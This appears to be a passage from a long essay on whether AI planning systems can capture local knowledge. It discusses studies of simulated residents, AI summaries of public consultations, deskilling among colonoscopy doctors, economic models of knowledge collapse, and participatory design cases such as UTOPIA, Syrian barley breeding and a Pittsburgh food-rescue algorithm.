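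*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The match was poor, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the gap. People over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst, which would matter to the neighbours of the basketball courts. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

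For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model so it could simulate them. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own when they repeated the survey two weeks later. The simulations' accuracy was also more even across racial and political groups than that of simulations built only from facts such as age and sex. Much of the improvement came from interviewing real people, which simulated residents are supposed to make unnecessary.

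A high average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for a small group, as the average flood risk hid the valley's. Suppose a model correctly predicts the views of 20 per cent of people in a community that makes up 3 per cent of a city's population, and 87 per cent of the city's other residents. Its overall accuracy is still 85 per cent. To find out how well the model works for that community, a planner has to survey its members. Planners have the most reason to simulate people's views where records are thin, which is also where they are least able to check the results.

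Residents also have factual knowledge, not just opinions. A capable model playing an older neighbour would probably object to a basketball court under her window, because people everywhere dislike noise at night. It could not mention that lorries already use her street as a short cut unless somebody had written that down. Simulated residents may therefore help a planner anticipate common objections and notice whom it has forgotten to consult, but they cannot replace the consultation.

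Much of what cities do with AI is more modest. Northeastern Global News' *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (2026) reports that Esteban Moro and Ryan Wang reviewed more than 100 studies and found planners increasingly exploring AI for flood prevention, pictures of future neighbourhoods and communication with the public. Planners can check a flood prediction against the next flood, but they cannot check a layout against results until people have lived in it for years.

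### Consultations and service requests

Governments use AI more readily to handle what residents have already said. In some cases this recovers knowledge that officials had but could not use. Goldsmith reports that New Jersey uses AI to link household records across its benefit programmes, and that this identifies about 100,000 families a year who qualify for help they would not otherwise have received. The offices that held these records had not shared them with each other.

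Public consultations are harder, because thousands of people may answer in their own words. In 2024 Australia's corporate regulator had staff and a language model each summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors gave the staff's summaries 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. The model, Llama 2, is now out of date. In 2025 the British government tried a newer tool, Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and reported that it sorted answers into themes almost exactly as officials did.

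A program can sort public comments correctly and still lose what they say. Suppose 2,000 people comment on a housing scheme, and one writes that the drain behind the school blocks every October. Filing this comment under "flooding" is correct, but if the summary reports only that 140 people worried about flooding, the planner will not learn about the drain, which may be the only fact in the consultation that should change the design. A human summariser under pressure might omit it too, so a fair test would compare the program with human summarisers.

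Such a test would take little work. Officials could take an old consultation, mark the comments that contain a checkable local fact, and count how many of those facts appear in the AI's summary and in the staff's. They could also record whether facts from small groups are left out more often. The British comparison measured agreement on themes, so it doesn't show whether summaries keep these facts. Omissions may also come from the instructions rather than the model's ability. If told to, a current model could probably list every specific claim about a place, however few people made it, and somebody could then check those claims on site.

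An accurate summary also carries over any distortion in the comments. In Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners*, the planning scholar Tom Sanchez cites a study of 115 California cities, which found that people who speak at public hearings are older, whiter, more male and more likely to own homes than average. He also says AI has made comments easier to produce and harder to trust, since an inbox might now receive 20,000 overnight. An AI planner that counts opinions will then give too much weight to whoever sends the most. It would be harder to fool if it looked for facts it could check, because repeating a false claim about a drain 20,000 times would not help the claim pass a check.

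Sanchez also describes a case in which officials held the missing information. In December 2025, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, listed a proposed data centre called Project Tango among the routine items on their agenda. Residents demanded "the real information", and in July 2026 the commissioners rejected the project after a meeting of more than 12 hours. As of October, the public still did not know who would have used the building. People can hardly say how a project would affect their street without knowing what it is.

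Some tools try to gather views in a form that is easier to combine. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, recommends Polis, which Taiwan used when ride-sharing rules divided the public. Participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements that others have written, and the software highlights those that people in opposing camps accept. This is a good way to find common ground, but it is less suited to finding things that few people know about, such as a particular drain, because most people would pass on a statement about something they have never seen.

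Tang's experience with New York's 311 line, which takes residents' questions and complaints, shows that a service request can disappear before any AI summarises it. In September 2026 Tang called with a question about a city identity card. The operator was helpful and brought in a Mandarin interpreter, but could not open a case because the system had no category for such requests. The operator could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 working days. An AI that analysed 311 cases by category would miss the problem, however capable it was. A model that worked from the calls themselves could find the problem and suggest the missing category, if the city kept the recordings and allowed their use.

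## Does relying on the planner wear away the knowledge it needs?

Farm chatbots and city consultations both depend on people who know a place because they work or live there. A planner could ask those people all the right questions this year, yet its advice could be so good that people rely on it instead of learning the place themselves, and in twenty years nobody could answer the same questions.

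Suppose the rice farmer's phone adviser gives her a sound sowing date every season. She may stop crumbling soil to decide when to plough, and her judgement may fade. Her daughter, who would have learned this skill by working beside her, never does. If every farm in the valley sows on the advised date, nobody finds out how sowing a week earlier would have gone. And if the district's farming newsletter starts taking its text from an AI, it stops publishing growers' own reports.

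### Novices who learn from weaker mentors

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2026) models how tacit knowledge passes from one generation of workers to the next. People are novices in the first half of their working lives and experts in the second. Experts need routine tasks done, and machines do some of them while novices do the rest. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow against a skill that a lender can neither inspect nor repossess, so the most they can offer for a place with a top expert is to work for nothing.

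Suppose each working expert needs 1.7 novices on average. The model has as many novices as experts, so the best 59 per cent of experts (1/1.7) train the whole next generation, and what the others know dies out. Skill therefore rises over time, and in the long run output grows each generation by a factor of

(novices per expert)^θ,

where θ is larger if exceptional experts are more common. With θ at 0.5, the value Ide uses for illustration, output grows by 30 per cent a generation.

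Suppose a machine takes over some of the routine work, so that each expert needs only 1.2 novices. No novice loses a job, because less skilled experts can now afford to hire. But the best 83 per cent of experts now do the training instead of the best 59 per cent, so growth falls to about 10 per cent a generation. If the machine is twice as productive as a novice at the tasks it takes over, output is at first 68 per cent higher than without the machine. It is still 19 per cent higher after two generations, about level after three and 16 per cent lower after four.

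The best experts would keep more training places open if novices could pay what the training is worth. Because novices can't, these experts automate the novices' tasks without bearing the full loss to later generations. Ide shows that total welfare can fall as a result if future incomes are given enough weight.

The result reverses if automation saves experts so much time that they take on more projects and more novices. Technologies that create new work for novices also raise growth in the model. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points to displacement. He cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting it cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, but also a Danish study that found little effect on earnings. The model depends on displaced juniors ending up with weaker mentors, and no one has yet tracked whether they do.

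Local knowledge could erode more than the model predicts. In the model, a novice who loses a good mentor learns a poorer version of the same craft. But a trainee harbour pilot who has to move to another port learns nothing about the first harbour's sandbars.

AI can also teach novices, as when it spread the best support agents' habits to newer staff. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with an AI detector did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study followed only six doctors. In both cases the AI taught something its data already contained, so neither shows that AI could replace a mentor whose knowledge nobody has recorded.

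### Do experts lose skill when they stop practising?

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector at the end of 2021. The detector marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the centres used it only on some days.

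The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

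Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the detector and grew less focused when working without it. An earlier experiment they cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such a tool. But the two groups of patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if those earlier rates had been partly luck.

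The results from days with AI also leave the cause of the decline in doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, more than on days without AI but less than before the AI arrived. In 20 randomised trials, such detectors had raised the rate by about 8 points on average. Either the doctors' skills had declined too much for the AI to make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Detection rates over the same months at Polish centres that never used the AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

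Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
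|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed from its starting point by more than chance could explain. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were probably between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than at the start. The Polish estimate was 31 per cent lower, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely.

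Both findings could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it, so any lapse in their attention may have had time to pass. The Norwegian count would also not show a decline limited to very small growths. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous ones.

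Other research offers little support for lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady, and an editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats the result as reassuring. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. AI may make experienced doctors less careful on the days they work without it, but nobody has yet shown that they lose the underlying skill.

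The Polish study also raises a problem for comparing planners with people. If doctors do worse without AI because they are used to having it, a trial that compares days with and without it will overstate what the AI adds. The fair baseline is how well they worked before they had AI, which an organisation can measure only before adopting it.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens when AI advice leads a whole community to study less. In their model, a person's decision succeeds only if she is right about both her own circumstances and general matters, such as how a crop disease spreads. When she works to learn about her own case, she also adds a little to what everyone knows, but she isn't rewarded for that contribution.

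Suppose a farmer can raise her chance of being right about her own field from 50 to 80 per cent by studying it, and that she succeeds only if general knowledge is also right. If general knowledge is right 90 per cent of the time, studying raises her chance of success by 27 points (0.9 × 30). If it is right only half the time, studying adds 15 points. Better general knowledge therefore makes her effort more worthwhile. AI advice about her own field reduces the benefit of studying it. If that advice alone is right 75 per cent of the time and studying would raise this only to 85, she gains 9 points (0.9 × 10) and may decide not to study.

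General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and technologies appear. If X is the stock of it this year, E is what people's learning adds and d is how fast the world changes, next year's stock X′ is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + d.

With X at 4, E at 1 and d at 0.05, the stock stays at 4. If AI advice halves people's effort, the stock falls towards 2.9. But a smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile, so people cut back again and the stock falls further. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if people's effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, this continues until no general knowledge is left, which they call knowledge collapse. Each person is right to take the advice, but the harm comes from the knowledge she no longer contributes. In the model, the best level of AI accuracy is therefore often intermediate.

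The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the implied policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This policy is drastic, given that the model's result depends on how sharply people cut their effort. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) judges the evidence partial and collapse far from guaranteed. The evidence includes a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel prefers better pooling of what people learn, which raises welfare in the Stone Center paper's model however accurate the AI is. Pooling is therefore a safer choice if nobody knows how close a collapse might be.

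The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in fields such as protein design. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge still falls but no longer reaches zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and do not overlap, so it has no elders to pass on what they know. That is a fair criticism of the collapse result, but in Ide's model, which includes elders, automation can still slow the spread of the best knowledge.

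The planners in the previous sections mostly have good information about general agronomy and poor information about any one farmer's fields, which is the opposite of the AI in this model. The model gives some reason for optimism about them, because general knowledge encourages people to learn about their own case. A chatbot that explains how long rice seed survives under water gives the farmer more reason to watch which field floods than one that only tells her to sow on Tuesday. With the second chatbot, she may stop watching before the planner has information about the sluice.

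### When everyone follows the same advice

People learn what works partly by seeing neighbours do something else. The subaks in Lansing and Kremer's simulation found good schedules by copying their most successful neighbour, which works only if neighbours do different things. A planner that gives every farm the same date also collects no evidence of how other dates would have turned out.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one AI trained on everyone's beliefs with several trained on local or specialised data. In its model, the local systems reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system leaves people worse informed about at least one thing. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to keep separate regional advisers even when one large model scores higher on average.

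Somebody still has to do the work of finding things out. Suppose a farmer who tests sowing dates on her own land harvests 3 tonnes but loses the equivalent of 1 tonne on the tests, which leaves her 2. A neighbour who copies her avoids that loss and does better, so more people copy. As fewer people test, the copied dates go out of date more often, until copying also yields 2 tonnes on average. The valley is then no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation that reproduced this result, known as Rogers' paradox, with an AI among the sources people could copy. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after its advice failed. This works only while people can still tell that the advice has failed and know how to test an alternative.

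Written knowledge can narrow in a similar way. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) discusses Peterson's version of knowledge collapse, in which AI makes a central set of views so easy to reach that people seldom encounter others. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates models that look up documents before they answer, and finds that their answers collapse when those documents are the models' own earlier output. Detecting AI text would not prevent this, because people can take an article's substance from a chatbot and write the words themselves. People already copied each other from the same few search results before AI, but AI makes copying much easier.

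The farm advice system in North Carolina favours documents from the farmer's own area. If a district newsletter printed a chatbot's general advice, such a system would rank it highly as a local source. Checking where the document was published would not reveal the problem, so somebody would have to find out whether its author had seen the field.

### When does losing a skill matter?

Tools have always replaced skills, and often everyone has gained. Few people would ask Bugis captains to give up their compasses so that their grandchildren can read the currents. Lost skills also make room for new ones. Ide cites an estimate that 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. One expert who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre (2025) summarised this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". On the other side, the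 expert cited the risk that an unsupervised AI repeats its mistakes on a massive scale.

Which side is right depends on whether people still need to catch the planner's failures. Suppose a planner gives bad advice for 50 fields in every 1,000, and farmers spot 60 per cent of these cases. They save 30 fields and lose 20. A better planner is wrong about only 30 fields, but farmers have grown used to following it and now spot 10 per cent. They save 3 and lose 27, so the valley is worse off even though the planner has improved. If the next planner is wrong about only 10 fields, farmers lose at most 10 even if they spot nothing, and their old skill is no longer needed for this purpose.

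That calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the 10 remaining errors all fall in one valley in the same wet spring, they could ruin a village where nobody still remembers how to cope. Losing a skill is safer when people have another way to catch the tool's errors in time. A captain can check one compass against another, but a missed adenoma may go unnoticed for years, and farmers discover a bad sowing date only after the seed has drowned.

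An organisation that still needs people's judgement can give them regular work that uses it. Colorado's score left the phone call to the social workers, so they still had to judge new allegations every morning. In Allegheny County, the workers who caught scores that were too low had learned to read the records before the score existed. Researchers have not tested whether workers who started later would catch as many of these errors.

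## Does participatory design bring local knowledge into the system?

In Colorado, the agency decided what its score should leave to the social workers. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or live with its results help make such choices. The practice took shape in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions feared that computers would take the skill out of their members' work. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn, who worked on several of the early projects, gives two reasons for it. Workers should have a say over the tools they must use, and skilled workers know things that designers don't, so they can help make better tools. A project can give workers a say and still fail to use their knowledge to make better tools.

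### Why typographers worked with cardboard

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union commissioned research on computer planning systems, with its local branches as advisers. Members found they could not apply the results to their daily work, so local members began choosing the problems, starting with ones every worker knew, and the researchers helped them investigate. In 1975 the project led to a national agreement that gave workers' representatives access to documents about their employers' software.

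The best-known project, UTOPIA, began in 1981. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design computer tools for page make-up, the work of arranging a newspaper's text and pictures, which typographers at the time did with a knife and paste.

The researchers first tried to describe the work from interviews, with little success. A typographer could say that he picked up the body text with the knife, placed it at the bottom of its area and adjusted it to the line, but he could not say how he handled the knife. Ehn compares what a designer learns from such a description to knowing the height of Mont Blanc, which tells you little about climbing it. The typographer could explain good layout only by pointing to good and bad pages.

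The team made more progress with mock-ups. One was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982 such printers existed only in research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could imagine how they would work with it. Typographers laid out pages at a mock-up of a computer workstation. They could then say that the screen had to be big enough to show a full spread, demonstrate what they meant by cropping a picture, and tell whether a design let them produce a balanced page.

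Polanyi's account of attention suggests why this worked. An interviewer asks the typographer to attend to the clues he normally relies on, the same shift of attention that paralyses the pianist. When he uses a mock-up, he attends to the page, as he does at work, while the designers watch. The method therefore needs designers who know enough about the trade to notice what matters, and Ehn says that designers must take part in users' work and users in design.

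UTOPIA's product did less well than its method. Several newspapers tested the system, but its vendor ran short of money and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. *Co-operative Design*, a look back over twenty years, describes the main results as the experience and the methods, not the pilot tool at the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet. Ehn does not compare pages made with the system to pages made on one designed without typographers. UTOPIA is good evidence that mock-ups draw out knowledge that interviews miss, but weak evidence that this knowledge led to a better tool.

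### Barley in the farmers' own fields

Plant breeding allows a stricter test, because researchers can weigh the harvest. Breeders usually choose new varieties on research stations, where the soil is uniform and conditions are controlled. Poor farmers in dry areas often benefit little from these varieties.

Ceccarelli (2015), in *Efficiency of Plant Breeding*, sets out the reason in a formula. It compares the gain on farms from choosing plants at a station with the gain from choosing them on the farms themselves:

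gain from station selection ÷ gain from farm selection = r × (hₛ / hₜ).

Here r is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the genes that raise yields at the station also raise them on farms. The values hₛ and hₜ measure how reliably a plot's yield reflects the plant's genes, rather than chance differences in soil and weather, at the station and on the farm. If the station's uniform plots are twice as reliable and r is 0.2, selecting at the station brings only 0.2 × 2, or 40 per cent, of the gain from selecting on the farm. Breeders often find correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between well-watered stations and poor farms. If r is negative, the best plants at the station tend to be among the worse ones on the farm.

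This is a reason to move the trials to villages but not to ask the farmers, since a breeder could plant test plots in a village and do all the choosing himself. In 1997 the plant breeders Salvatore Ceccarelli and Stefania Grando, of an international research centre for dry-area farming in Syria, began an experiment that could separate the effect of where plants are chosen from the effect of who chooses them. They planted 208 plots of barley at two research stations and in nine villages. Farmers and a breeder each chose the best plants at the stations and in the villages.

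The following year the researchers grew the chosen lines and compared them. Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues' *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding II. Response to selection* reports that where the selection took place mattered more than who did it. The farmers' and the breeder's choices seldom differed in grain yield. When they did, the breeder had chosen better at the station and the farmers had chosen better in their own fields. Ceccarelli and Grando's *Decentralized Participatory Plant Breeding* describes the farmers' advantage there as slight.

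Most of the local information therefore came from the field itself. Dry soil and erratic rain killed or stunted poorly suited plants regardless of who was watching. A planner could get this part of the benefit from test plots without participation, if it knew which fields to use.

Farmers' judgement added something to the breeders'. According to *Efficiency of farmers’ selection in a participatory barley breeding programme in Jordan*, farmers' scores rose with grain yield at every location, but breeders' scores did not always. Farmers in dry areas preferred tall plants and farmers in wet areas preferred short ones, while breeders gave tall plants high marks everywhere. Tall barley tends to fall over where rain is plentiful, so the farmers were probably judging height by their own conditions.

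*Farmer participation in barley breeding in Syria, Morocco and Tunisia* (Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues, 2001) found that in Syria, selection by farmers in farmers' fields identified the highest-yielding lines significantly better than any other method. It also found that farmers almost entirely neglected disease resistance, which breeders took into account. Farmers may have been right that disease seldom mattered on their land, or they may have judged the plants in seasons when little disease appeared. Breeders can test for resistance by deliberately infecting the lines at a station, which farmers would not want done in their own fields.

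The programme divided the work so that it could use both breeders' and farmers' judgement. Breeders made the crosses at the station. Farmers then tested and chose among the offspring over three years, deciding for themselves how to fertilise and rotate the crop. The best lines went back to the station as parents for the next round.

The clearest success was a variety called Zanbaka. The official system had rejected it about ten years earlier, but farmers in the programme slowly took it up. In the drought of 2000 they had to feed all their seed to their sheep. The programme then handed out new seed, which farmers planted on 50 hectares, and within two years Zanbaka covered 3,500 hectares in an area where conventional breeding had never had any effect. Ceccarelli also reports that official trials in Syria rejected three barley varieties that farmers later grew on 10,000 to 50,000 hectares,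 while Algerian farmers took up only 2 of 16 approved barleys.

Adoption is a demanding test because a farmer who chooses badly loses her own harvest. But farmers often ignore approved varieties because they cannot buy the seed, so the programme may have raised adoption partly by supplying it. Farmers did not create Zanbaka, which already existed, but they reversed a wrong decision to discard it. The evidence comes mainly from the breeders who ran the programme, and nobody compared adoption in its villages with adoption in similar villages that got seed without taking part in the selection.

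### Voting on who gets the food

Breeders could weigh the harvest, but many plans involve choices that measurement cannot settle. At 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Each of the charity's dispatchers handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations, largely because dispatchers chose whoever was convenient or came to mind. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design an algorithm to suggest where each donation should go.

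The researchers started with the factors people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and kept those with reliable data, including travel time, the area's poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation. Participants then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get the food. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor, producing a scoring formula for that person. Most participants also wrote their own formula by giving points to each factor.

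Participants' choices revealed a little more than their stated rules. Fifteen people had both a formula they wrote themselves and one estimated from their choices, and 14 of them answered 50 new questions to test the two. The estimated formulas correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of their answers, against 78 per cent for the written ones. Ten of the 15 preferred the estimated formula. For many of them it was also the more recent, which may explain part of its lead.

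How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member favoured short journeys when she compared pairs, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work, but favoured poor areas when she wrote rules. She kept the version based on her comparisons and said that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

For each donation, every person's formula ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives more points to higher-ranked recipients. On average, participants chose to give staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

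Suppose each group ranks three pantries, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. Staff and donors rank them A, B, C, the recipient organisations rank them B, C, A and the volunteers B, A, C. Pantry A scores 2 × 46 + 2 × 11 + 19 = 133, and B scores 46 + 11 + 2 × 24 + 2 × 19 = 143. B wins because nobody ranked it last, although staff and donors, with 57 per cent of the votes, put A first.

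Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Compared with the dispatchers' decisions, the algorithm's would have changed the results as follows:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median distance of a delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | Not in the comparison here |
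| Median poverty rate of the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | Not in the comparison here |

The charity wanted to share food more fairly without longer drives, and on paper the algorithm does this. But the comparison does not show that participation was responsible. A lottery shared the food even more equally, and engineers working alone might also have written a rule that favoured poor and nearby recipients. Lee and colleagues would have needed to compare their algorithm with such a rule to measure what the participants added. They also tested it only on paper, so they did not find out whether recipients would have accepted the food.

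The participants supplied mostly values, such as how many extra miles were worth driving to reach a poorer area. They supplied fewer facts about particular places, because the researchers kept only factors with reliable data. One staff member mentioned a recipient who loves peaches and bakes peach pies, and said that a computer would never know such things. Dispatchers can still use such knowledge, because the algorithm shows them its top twelve suggestions and they make the decision.

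Staff did learn something they could have found out by asking. They had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member realised she had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained.

### Forecasts from vending-machine workers

Lee and colleagues' participants trusted the algorithm they had helped to build, but their trust does not show that it captured their knowledge. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment that involved both trust and knowledge. Workers at a company in the Tokyo area chose the drinks for its vending machines. Kawaguchi wrote an algorithm that recommended products for each machine every week and revised its estimates as sales came in. The algorithm raised revenue in simulations.

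The workers mostly ignored the advice, even though the company rewarded them for higher sales. According to HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where Kawaguchi worked, they said they ignored it because of the extra work, and the best performers were the most likely to do so. When workers did follow the advice, they avoided using it on the busiest machines, where a mistake would presumably cost the most.

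Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Asking about new products makes sense because the algorithm has no sales history for them, just as the car-parts company's algorithm had none for a new part. A correct forecast gives the algorithm the right number from the start, and sales data gradually correct a wrong one. Suppose the algorithm gives a forecast the same weight as two weeks of data. If a worker forecasts 30 cans a week and the machine sells 20, the estimate after four weeks is (2 × 30 + 4 × 20) / 6, or about 23, and it keeps moving towards 20.

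After the system included their forecasts, workers followed its advice somewhat more, and the best performers became more likely than others to follow it. But HKUST (2023) calls the increase slight and says the experiment failed to raise revenue because most advice still went unused.

The good workers may have become more willing to follow the advice because it now reflected what they knew, or simply because somebody had asked for their forecasts. A further experiment could separate these explanations. The company would collect forecasts from every worker but use only those from a random half of the workers in the algorithm, without telling anyone which half. If that half followed the advice more than the others did, or sold more, the forecasts themselves had improved the advice.

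### When participation changes nothing

Telling designers how a job is done can also work against the workers who do it. In 1974 Swedish State Railways planned a computer system called ISA-KLAR for its locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Management put at least one union representative on each project group, and the groups interviewed workers about how they did their jobs. The workers' answers helped build a system that would tell them what to do. It broke their work down into steps such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a pin, each with a set time.

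After two years the union set up its own investigation, with 14 members and help from Ehn's colleagues. It found that workers lost a lot of time looking for tools and spare parts. The union had raised planning problems in management's groups and asked for them to be solved before anybody timed the work, but management and its consultants carried on with the system. The question of whether workers would plan their own work in future never reached the agenda. This was discounting, since management had the information and did not dispute it.

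The union got results when it could say no. With the national union's backing, it demanded a halt until the two sides had agreed on rules for the system, and management accepted. Ehn concluded that participation alone is not enough, and that workers need their own investigation first. The Örebro union also asked management to count the cost of such investigations as part of the investment. This kind of power has limits, since a 1977 Swedish law made employers negotiate before major changes but let the employers decide if the talks failed.

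AI projects vary just as widely in how much say they give people. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) concludes that participatory AI "lacks a shared ethos or set of principles", so a project with that label can offer residents anything from a survey that nobody reads to a veto. What happens when participants object is a better guide to how much say they have. A line of barley that the Syrian farmers rejected went no further, and the charity's dispatchers could overrule the algorithm, but ISA-KLAR's representatives could only attend meetings.

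Critics also complain that participation is work, often unpaid. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, and 8 of their 23 participants still dropped out, mostly because their schedules or jobs changed. If those who stay have the most free time, the system will reflect what they know. Ehn admits that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, sometimes to the point of giving up. His remedy was to make sessions more playful, with role play and games, and to guarantee that the results would count. Paying people properly and asking for less of their time would also help.

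Even willing participants may not represent everybody affected. The charity recruited by email, and all but one participant was white. None of the clients who eat the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients seldom know where the food comes from, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that pantry staff spoke for them. But a client may know that her pantry opens only when she is at work, and that should affect where the food goes.

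How much it matters who takes part depends on what the planner is trying to learn. One person can tell the planner that the drain behind the school blocks every October, even if she isn't typical. But when 23 people decide how many miles it is worth driving to reach a poorer neighbourhood, anyone left out has no influence on the answer. A planner looking for facts should seek out the people most likely to know them, but it needs a fair sample to set priorities.

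The amount of work is a harder problem, because participation has to be repeated wherever conditions differ. *Decentralized-participatory plant breeding* (Ceccarelli and Grando, 2004) reports that differences in how barley lines performed from one farmer's field to the next accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in trials in a wet Syrian village and 88 per cent in a dry one, so there the best line depended mostly on whose field it was. The programme ran 82 trials in 2003 and 152 in 2004, but still covered too few villages to affect the country's harvest.

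Ceccarelli and Grando reply that trial results show where to save money. If two farmers rank the same lines in the same order year after year, one of them can stop. They also say that the method need not cost more than conventional breeding, and that handing the work to local teams seemed to reduce costs considerably. Prototypes for a software planner are now cheap too, because a coding model can build a working version of a tool in the time it once took to paint a cardboard one. The typographer's time at the mock-up is still expensive, and simulated residents cannot replace it because a model can imitate only the skill that somebody has recorded.

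In *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, a study of a tool for planning supplies to refugee camps, Dekker argues that participation is worth these drawbacks because people who join the design can change an algorithm while developers are still building it. Transparency rules and regulation usually apply only afterward. In Örebro, participants could change the design only after two years and a threat to stop the project.

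### Which unseen knowledge each method reaches

A planner may lack knowledge because nobody sent it a record, because nobody asked, because people can show the knowledge but not state it, or because the knowledge exists only in a continuing practice. The methods above address different ones of these reasons.

| Method | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own investigation (Örebro) | Facts that nobody asked about, such as missing spare parts | Skills that workers cannot describe |
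| Mock-ups (UTOPIA) | Skills that show in performance | Rare events that no trial session includes |
| Trials in farmers' fields (Syria) | The field's own conditions, and judgement that farmers cannot fully explain | Dangers that do not appear in the trial years |
| Formulas built from choices (412 Food Rescue) | The unstated weight people give to recorded factors | Facts that no database holds, such as the peach pies |
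| Forecasts as starting values (vending machines) | A number that nobody had asked for | The reason behind the number |

Asking for records that nobody has sent is more natural than using any of these methods to get them. A planner can ask for the rice farmer's notebook, although it may first learn from a conversation that she keeps one.

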